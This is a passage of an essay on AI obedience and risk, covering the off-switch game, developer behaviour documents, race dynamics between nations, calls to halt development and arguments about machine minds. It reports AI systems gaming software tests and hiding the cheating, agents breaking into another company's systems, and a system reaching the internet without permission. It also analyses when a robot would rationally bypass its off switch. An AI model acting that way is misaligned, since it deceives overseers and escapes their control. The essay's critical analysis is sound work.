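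An intelligent servant also sometimes has to depart from an order. For example, a good secretary who is told to post a letter will not post it after noticing that the envelope has the wrong name on it. Complete obedience to a person's words therefore conflicts with intelligence, as Wiener thought. Obeying the person's wishes completely need not conflict with it, but the servant has to work out what those wishes are and may be wrong.

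Three years later Wiener worried about servants who obey too well. His book describes a kind of powerful man who is delighted to find a mechanical subordinate that never talks back and will not give him even "a questioning glance" when his plans are immoral. The two worries are compatible if the machine is skilful and literal but cannot judge whether it should do what people ask. A perfectly obedient machine is also only as safe as whoever gives the orders, as with the Robot soldiers in Čapek's play.

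### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell gave the example of a coffee-fetching robot that has a reason to avoid being switched off. As a remedy, he proposed giving a machine the goal of providing what people want, while leaving it uncertain what that is. If somebody reaches for the switch, the machine can take this as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell and three colleagues turned the idea into a simple game in which a robot has three choices (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It can carry out a planned action without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know how much the action is worth to them.

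Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 9 − 2 = 7.

If it waits for a person who judges perfectly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Waiting is worth 2 more because the person prevents an expected loss of 2. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even though it has no rule about switches and is fairly confident in its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

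Now suppose the person errs one time in five, whichever kind of action the robot proposes. They allow only 80% of the good actions and let through 20% of the bad ones:

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8.

This is less than 7, so the robot does better by acting without asking. The change comes mostly from the person blocking good actions by mistake. With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring once the person errs more than 2 times in 11, or about 18% of the time.

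The table gives the same calculation for a robot that is less sure and one that is surer.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person who errs one time in five | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 60% sure waits even for a person with fairly poor judgment. If the person's judgment is worse than that, the robot switches itself off, since 0 is better than −2. A robot that is 99% sure waits only for a person who is almost never wrong.

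The type of mistake also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, a person who wrongly blocks a +10 action one time in five would wrongly allow a −20 action only about one time in 17. Waiting is then worth about 7.08, slightly more than acting, so the robot waits. People can therefore make some mistakes and still keep a machine like this under control, provided they are good at recognising disasters.

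A robot should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has little idea, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a machine far more intelligent than its owners might come to see them as toddlers too. Its greater ability would then give it less reason to defer, even though it still wanted only what was best for them.

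Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but this would make it less useful. A robot that is very unsure what people want is bad at choosing actions to propose, and it gets worse as the number of available actions grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that is too certain to accept correction and one that is too inefficient to help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which lets the person communicate preferences to the robot first, also finds that a robot facing a fallible person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Some uncertainty may not be enough, since the robot in the example above went ahead when it was 90% sure.

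The more serious difficulty is that the robot estimates the probabilities itself. Suppose it is 99% sure that an action is good when the true chance is 50%. If the person overseeing it errs one time in five, the robot calculates a value of 9.7 for acting and 7.9 for waiting, so it acts at once. The true values are −5 for acting and +2 for waiting. People most need the switch when a machine is confident and wrong, which is also when the machine in the game has the least reason to respect it.

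Wiener's objection still partly applies to Russell's proposal. Designers no longer have to specify what people want, but they do have to specify how people's choices reveal it, and they can get that wrong too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that in their model the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Still, the proposal improves on a fixed goal, because a machine that treats its goal as settled learns nothing from a person's attempt to stop it.

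### Written instructions for present-day systems

Developers train today's leading AI systems on a great deal of text and then towards behaviour they want, rather than building them as players of this game. Some developers describe this behaviour in public documents. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then requests from users.

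Anthropic's document addresses the choice that troubled Asimov, between a robot that kills on command and one that overrules people for their own good. It separates obeying an order from accepting correction. Claude may refuse to help with something it judges seriously wrong, but it should not lie to its developers, sabotage their work or resist shutdown or retraining. For now, Anthropic puts this kind of safety above Claude's other values because imperfect training could leave a model with mistaken values that it does not recognise. This is close to the reasoning in the off-switch game. A robot that followed Anthropic's document would refuse to kill but would let people turn it off, a combination that none of Asimov's rankings guarantees.

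In Asimov's stories, the laws are part of the robot's brain, and it cannot break them. But a behaviour document influences a model only through training, which makes the described behaviour more likely. If training also rewards something else, the model may learn that as well. Even when the document is well written, the scores that developers use in training can differ from it, as Wiener's imitation of a purpose differs from the real one.

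In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, its standard set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the testing software, extracted answers it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. METR's account is unlikely to be biased against OpenAI, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it before publication.

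METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

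Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports the highest and lowest figures, which differ by a factor of about 24. R&D World gives the middle one, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. An employer who paid for results on these tasks would have the same difficulty judging the model's ability, perhaps without realizing it.

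The boat had no information about what its designers wanted except the score, whereas Sol can read instructions, and models of its kind can usually explain what a task is for. Sol also hid what it had done, which a program that had simply misunderstood the task would have had no reason to do. This weakens a common reply to Wiener, that machines intelligent enough to be dangerous will also understand what people mean. They probably will, but they may not act on that understanding. Training could have produced the concealment by penalising only the cheating that graders noticed, so it does not show that the model had a general wish to deceive people.

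METR caught enough cheating on software tests to distrust its own results. Such cheating does little damage in itself, but the same tendency can lead a system to act outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how a test's scoring worked.

Developers may be able to use AI systems to correct such faults, as Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues argue in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). An alignment failure is a mismatch between what a system does and what people intend. If this approach works, it would answer part of Wiener's worry about speed, since people would no longer have to find and repair every fault themselves. But an automated researcher also needs a measure of success. If it can see the test for good behaviour, it may produce a model that passes the test but doesn't behave well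 elsewhere, just as Sol passed software tests without doing the work. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests secret and checking the repaired model on unfamiliar tasks. These checks only cover failures that developers have thought to test for, which is the limit Wiener saw in failsafe devices.

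## Whether people would build such machines, refuse them or accept them as successors

People who find such safeguards too weak can take the simpler option of not building the machine. People do not make everything they know how to make. Dozens of countries could probably have built nuclear weapons by now, but only nine have them. Whether people show the same restraint with thinking machines depends on what builders stand to gain and what they expect other builders to do.

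### Profit and survival

Profit is the most obvious reason to build such machines. Čapek's young Rossum made Robots because workers were expensive. People earn roughly half of the world's income by working, more than $50 trillion a year, and a machine that could do all of their reasoning could compete for a large part of it. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about 1.5% of what people earn from work, so investors can think the spending worthwhile even if they are far from sure it will succeed.

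The spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it pays for computers that run existing products. A company can also make plenty of money from machines that do one job well. But a company can build a thinking machine without ever deciding to, by repeatedly improving the machine it already sells, as long as each improvement pays for itself.

The people who profit may also escape most of the cost if something goes wrong. If a company causes a trillion dollars of damage, it goes bankrupt, and its shareholders lose only what their shares were worth. A risk can therefore be worth taking for them even when it is terrible for everybody else.

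I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, takes Good to mean that people faced so many looming problems, such as the nuclear arms race and pollution, that only an intelligence greater than their own could save them.

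Even if people need the machine, they may not need it early. Suppose they have a 1% chance each year of destroying themselves by other means, and that an ultraintelligent machine would end that danger but has a 10% chance of destroying them itself. If they build it now, they have a 90% chance of surviving. If they first spend ten years on safety and cut the machine's risk to 2%, they also have to survive those ten years, so their chance falls slightly, to about 89%. But if the yearly danger is only 0.1%, waiting raises their chance to 97%. Good was writing three years after the Cuban missile crisis, when a high estimate of the yearly danger was reasonable.

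Good later changed his mind, according to Barrat, who prints part of a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Writing about himself in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Barrat's account depends on this one private document. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton.

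### Rivalry between nations

C. Maxwell Cade, a British writer, treated competition as central to the question in 1966, in passages that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length. He expected political leaders to realise slowly that people could build machines with superhuman thinking ability, and that building them would take a major national effort. A country that had paid for such a machine would want to use it fully, including for decisions of national policy. The machine's advice would suffer if leaders kept information from it, but if they gave it everything, they would in effect surrender the country to its judgment.

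Cade thought a country led by such an intelligence would quickly dominate the world, and that this was enough to guarantee that somebody would build one. Other countries would then have to hand power to "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a country that already had. He expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published in the same year, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals the machine off so that no enemy can tamper with it. The computer soon detects a Soviet counterpart. The two machines join forces and use the missiles to make both governments obey. The Americans cannot switch their machine off because its defenses also keep them out.

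Cade may have overestimated the value of a lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but did not come to rule the world. A thinking machine might give a bigger advantage, especially if it could widen the lead by designing better machines. But expecting an advantage is enough to start a race, whether or not the winner gets one.

### When restraint is stable

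A simple game shows when rivals would hold back from building an ultraintelligent machine. Two countries each choose whether to build one, without knowing the other's choice. If only one builds and it keeps control of its machine, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If neither builds, or if both build and keep control, neither gets ahead and both score 0. But if either country builds, people may lose control, in which case each country loses 100. To keep the sums simple, the chance of losing control is the same whether one country builds or both do.

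With a 5% chance of disaster, building alone is worth

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

The table gives one country's score for each combination of choices.

| Chance of disaster | This country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −14.5 |
| 5% | Build | 4.5 | −5 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −28 |
| 20% | Build | −12 | −20 |

At 5%, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and score −5, although both would score 0 if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that lead to a bad result for both sides. Promising to hold back does not help, because each country gains by breaking its promise.

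At 20%, neither country wants to build first. A country that expects its rival to hold back scores 0 by holding back too and −12 by building, so restraint is stable once both have settled on it. But a country that expects its rival to build scores −20 by building and −28 by holding back, so a race is also stable. Two countries that dread the machine may therefore build it because they don't trust each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

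How much the countries need to trust each other depends on the danger. If the chance of disaster is 20%, holding back leaves a country 12 better off than building if its rival also holds back, and 8 worse off if its rival builds. Holding back is the better choice if the country thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to hold back. In general, if the chance of disaster is *p*, that likelihood must be greater than (1 − *p*) / 10*p*.

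| Chance of disaster | Confidence in the rival's restraint that makes holding back worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | Over 90% |
| 20% | Over 40% |
| 50% | Over 10% |

One game changes into the other when the chance of disaster is 1 in 11, or about 9%. That figure depends on the payoffs. If the lead were worth only 1 point instead of 10, restraint could be stable at any chance of disaster above about 1%. So people who say the winner of this race will rule the world make the race more likely, if others believe them.

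Each country also acts on its own estimate of the danger, so the more optimistic one can lead both to build. If one puts the danger at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build whatever the other does. The second then does best to build too, although it expects to score −20.

Assuming that a race is no more dangerous than a single project understates the risk of racing, because rivals in a hurry skip tests. If the chance of disaster is 20% with one builder but above 28% with two, a country does better to hold back even when its rival is building, because the second project adds more danger than the lost lead is worth.

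Countries can also change their choices over time. If building a machine takes years of visible steps, a country can respond to each step its rival takes. Even at 5%, a country that cheats might then gain 4.5 once and lose 5 in every later round, so cheating would leave it worse off if it cares enough about the future. But this works only if the others notice the cheating before the cheat's lead is decisive.

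Restraint between countries therefore depends heavily on inspection. More than two dozen researchers proposed one method in October 2026. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley, explain it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making the chips that companies use to train leading AI systems and instead make chips that can run existing systems but are useless in practice for training new ones. Training would stop for about ten years. Factories are easier to watch than programs, and a handful of firms dominate much of the chip supply chain. Inspectors would still have to deal with the training chips that companies already own.

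Companies in one country can hold back from building such machines more easily than countries can, because their government can fine any company that builds one. If the fine is greater than the gain from building alone, each company can hold back without having to trust the others. No government can impose such a fine on the United States or China.

### The case for refusing

In Samuel Butler's novel Erewhon, the Erewhonians refuse such machines. They destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years and banned further improvements. The figure of 271 was a compromise, reached after years of argument over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen. A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" is said to have halved the population before the anti-machinists won. When the narrator arrives centuries later, his watch gets him into trouble with the authorities.

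Butler was joking about the mangle, but any real ban also needs a cutoff. Present-day proposals set it at an amount of computing power or a score on a test, and some useful machine will always fall just outside the limit. The Erewhonians also have an advantage that real countries lack, because mountains cut them off from their neighbours. Their isolation does not last, and the book ends with the narrator's scheme to ship Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland. He observes that they have no gunpowder, so if they resist, his party can capture as many as it likes.

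A person can also object to such machines without fearing them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers could in some sense make a judge's or psychiatrist's decisions, but argued that people should not give them such tasks. He thought some decisions call for wisdom that comes only from living a human life, which a machine has not done.

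This argument does not weaken as machines improve, unlike arguments that they will fail. But it supports refusing only certain uses, and a general-purpose machine makes all its uses available at once. Companies sold chatbots for general use without anyone deciding that they should act as therapists, and many people now confide in them as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want people to refuse to build such machines. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot choose the goals the systems end up with. They expect a machine far more intelligent than people to pursue its own strange aims with resources that people need to live. They add that developers would have to succeed on the first try, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. They propose an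 international treaty under which nobody could keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision, and countries would be ready to use force against violators.

In the game, Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of disaster close to 100%. A country then has almost nothing to gain by building, so it should hold back even if it is nearly sure that its rival will not. But their estimate requires every step of their argument to be close to certain. If the argument had five steps, each 90% likely, the conclusion would be only about 59% likely. People can still agree with them about building without accepting their number, because a 20% chance of disaster is enough to make restraint worth having. At 20%, though, a country needs some reason to trust its rival before it holds back, and threatening to bomb the rival's data centres is a poor way to build that trust.

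Milder calls for a halt have attracted more support. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company complied. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Its first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

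The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with it, in which 64% said that people should not develop superhuman AI until somebody proves it safe and controllable, or should never develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns on this subject, and few people would tell a pollster that they oppose waiting for proof of safety. The 64% figure therefore probably overstates how many would make real sacrifices, though the 5% figure is harder to dismiss.

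In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders went further than the Statement. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that his bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A permanent ban is simpler to state than a conditional one because nobody has to decide when the proof is good enough. But it also gives up the benefits of a safe machine, including the rescue that Good hoped for in 1965.

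### Machines as heirs

Some people would accept such machines as successors that replace people in directing events. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this view in *Mind Children* (1988). The title refers to the idea that intelligent machines would be people's descendants.

Moravec conceded that such machines "threaten our existence". But he thought people had little choice but to build them if their culture was to survive, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy one that stood still. He argued that a bigger and more capable culture can spot and survive larger dangers, which come less often, so one that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting forever. On this view, what matters is that the culture goes on, even if the beings who carry it are no longer human.

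His examples do not support hurrying. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in 100 million years, so waiting another century adds about one chance in a million of being hit by one. The sun will not make the Earth uninhabitable for hundreds of millions of years. A deadly virus is a more urgent danger, but people can prepare for it with vaccines, without giving up their place to machines.

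Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn from reward, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity and could decide how the world should run, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people should be proud of bringing about a great transition in the history of the universe, from things that reproduce to things that are designed.

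Sutton's first reason is the rivalry argument, which is only as strong as the obstacles to an agreement. His last reason infers control from intelligence, as Turing did, and has the same gap. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as death is inevitable and people still seek medical care. Sutton's pride also depends on the judgment that the successors would be worth having.

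George Eliot described successors that might not be conscious. At the end of her 1879 chapter on self-reproducing machines, in a passage that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes, the gloomy narrator imagines a planet of beings "blind and deaf as the inmost rock". They make changes as delicate as those of human language, without sensation or impulse. They might have silent speeches and discussions, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". The narrator wonders whether people's awareness is a useless burden that a more efficient race would do without.

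Good considered the same possibility in 1970. He wrote that if machines took over and people died out, the society of machines might continue in a complex and interesting way, but it would all apparently be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest. He did not think this the worst outcome, because he gave a world with no conscious beings a value of zero and gave a negative value to societies in which most people live in misery so that a few can live in luxury. By the same reckoning, a world with no conscious beings is worse than any world in which people are on the whole glad to be alive, so his remark does not support Moravec or Sutton unless human life is mostly miserable.

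Moravec and Sutton can reply that the machines might be conscious and enjoy their lives, in which case Eliot's picture would not apply. But there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and a machine that had learned from human writing would describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. People who handed over the world because they believed such descriptions could not take it back if they discovered they were wrong.

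The comparison with children is also incomplete, because parents expect their children to outlive them but not to push them aside. The only reason other families get no say in whether someone has children is that they lose nothing by it. Succession would affect everyone alive, including the majority in the poll who want no such machine yet. Even if the successors were conscious and happy, it would be unfair for a few companies to decide for everyone else.

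### What builders and governments did in 2026

Until recently there was little evidence about whether builders would hold back, because nobody had a machine that frightened them. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026. In September, another of its systems got onto the internet without permission, and the company then stopped training its most capable models. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, once the company had tightened security and blocked internet access.

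Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because no incident forced it. On 30 November the company said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from data. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, which makes up some of the lost time.

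A six-week delay is short given how fast Anthropic is moving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company did nothing for six weeks of the year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

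The delay did not obviously cost Anthropic money either. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's rise is weak evidence, since the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, but it suggests that investors don't punish every delay.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay was shorter than a typical lead, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if a delay meant falling behind. In February, Semafor had reported that Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant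 lead over its competitors. A company in the game would reason the same way if it did not expect its rivals to hold back.

Amodei also wants developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, to keep an intelligence explosion from running out of control. He recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14. A company that would accept a longer wait only if every other company had to do the same is again behaving as the game predicts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping altogether partly because of the kind of rivalry Cade describes, saying that authoritarian states "must not" build AI first. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

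Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could well work for practices that companies would rather adopt than lose good staff over. It is less likely to stop companies from building a machine that every competitor wants, and Amodei admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field.

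Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine. *People must remain in control of the future* states that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI also complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards, which is the same lack of trust as in the stag hunt. As a first step, it published its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Rivals could use the figures, and such disclosures build trust only if outsiders can check them.

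Employees of AI companies also asked for a slower pace in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". All these appeals may have mixed motives, since rules that a rich company can afford may keep out poorer ones. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump and his allies dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving. But Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to make the leading companies stop their own training, which rules that only kept out newcomers would not do.

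Trump sees AI as a contest with China. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that instead of guardrails the country needs only a "SMART PRESIDENT". In the game, he rates the prize as high and the danger as low, so he would build regardless of what China did. At the end of September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It may make the companies' conduct easier to see, but it does not let any of them count on the others to keep to it.

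The United States may pass safety legislation even if the president does not change his position. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic victories in the November elections and public concern have made such legislation more likely. Under a law of the kind Amodei supports, American companies would not have to trust one another, but they would still face Chinese competitors. Amodei therefore also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer pause. To China, these controls look like an attempt to win the race, and they give its government less reason to hold back. In September the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each could learn about the other's accidents through it, but not whether the other was training a more powerful machine.

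## Whether machines have become as logical and capable as people

How long the two governments have to build trust depends on how close anyone is to building a thinking machine. Some people argue that nobody ever will, because machines lack something that people have. Some of them name a task that they say no machine will ever do, and a machine could prove them wrong by doing it. Others say that machines lack something internal, such as feelings, and a machine could not prove that it feels anything even if it did everything that people do.

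### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated so exactly that a machine can check every proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can settle every question of arithmetic. Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013) sums up the result as "more is true in mathematics than can be proved". A statement that one system cannot prove may still be provable in another.

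Gödel gave every symbol, statement and proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Claims about what the system can prove then become claims about numbers, which the system can express. He used this to construct a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, G would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove G, and G is true because it has no proof in the system. Anyone can add G to the axioms, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

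The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against thinking machines in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961). A machine that proves theorems by fixed rules is in effect a formal system, so if it is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), there is a sentence G that it cannot prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that, for any machine, people can do something it cannot. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and inferred that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

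Gödel was sympathetic to this conclusion. In an essay on Gödel's challenge to Turing, Wilfried Sieg recounts that Gödel claimed in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. Gödel was more careful in a 1951 lecture, concluding that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no one can ever solve. In 1972 he looked for support in set theory, where he thought people might have a way of finding ever stronger axioms about infinity that no machine could use.

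When Turing described the objection in 1948, he said that a machine must sometimes fail to answer a mathematical question if its users are "not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result". In a 1951 radio talk he argued that mathematicians make mistakes, and that this is unavoidable if they are to find entirely new methods. The objection is a comparison between a machine that may never be wrong and a person who often is. If the machine may also try methods that nobody has proved sound, it can assert its own G, but it will assert some falsehoods too, as mathematicians do.

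In his 1950 paper Turing added that a person who finds a question that one machine cannot answer correctly has not beaten all machines, because another machine may be able to answer it. The British philosopher C. H. Whiteley later gave a human parallel with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, and everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that he has no mind.

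The weakest step in Lucas's argument is probably the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the machine is consistent, and nobody knows this about a program with billions of adjustable numbers. People are unreliable judges of consistency even for short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, published axioms for arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them nine years later. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the objection about consistency in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so only what they accept after reflection counts. But people can also build machines that check and correct their own work.

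The argument concerns a very narrow kind of performance. A machine that could do everything except prove its own Gödel sentence, G, could still run a company or an army.

### Felt emotion and unwritten rules

In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, the Manchester brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of its own thoughts and feelings, and not by "the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work, grieve when its valves fused and be warmed by flattery. A good sonnet would not be enough, because Jefferson's condition depends on why the machine wrote it.

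Turing replied that on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same would be true of other people, but instead of arguing about it we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that people mean a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance.

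Chatbots can now hold this kind of conversation, but that has not settled the matter. We extend the polite convention to other people partly because they have bodies and histories like ours, which chatbots lack. Because chatbots learned from human writing, their ability to talk fluently about feelings is weak evidence either way. Jefferson may be right that machines feel nothing. That would matter a great deal to anyone thinking of accepting them as successors, but it would not stop a machine from doing a person's job.

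Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, argued from 1965 that skill does not reduce to rules. A good chess player sees that one part of the board matters before counting out moves, and Dreyfus thought no list of instructions could reproduce this perception. He argued that applying any rule takes judgment, and so does applying a further rule about when to use the first. Turing had considered a simpler argument of this kind in 1950, using the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he distinguished these from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Both people and machines may obey laws of behaviour in everything they do without being able to state them.

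Dreyfus argued from what skill feels like, but his conclusion was about what machines could do, so it could be tested. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a furious draft reply, his MIT colleague Papert (1968) separated three claims: that machines have some limit in principle, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what machines could already do. Papert thought the first claim would be of little use unless Dreyfus could say where the limit was. On the other two, he complained that Dreyfus wrote about chess as if nothing had happened since a child beat an unfinished program in 1960. A chess program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

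Papert was right about capacity, but Dreyfus was also right that programs built from hand-written rules would be brittle. Nobody can write out the rules that today's trained systems follow, and Dreyfus thought roughly the same was true of chess masters. His mistake was to treat a good argument against hand-written rules as an argument against every method.

People had told Turing of many other things that a machine would never do, such as be kind, tell right from wrong, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. They seldom gave reasons. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had little storage and each served one purpose, much as English children may conclude that everybody speaks English.

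### Turing's two forecasts

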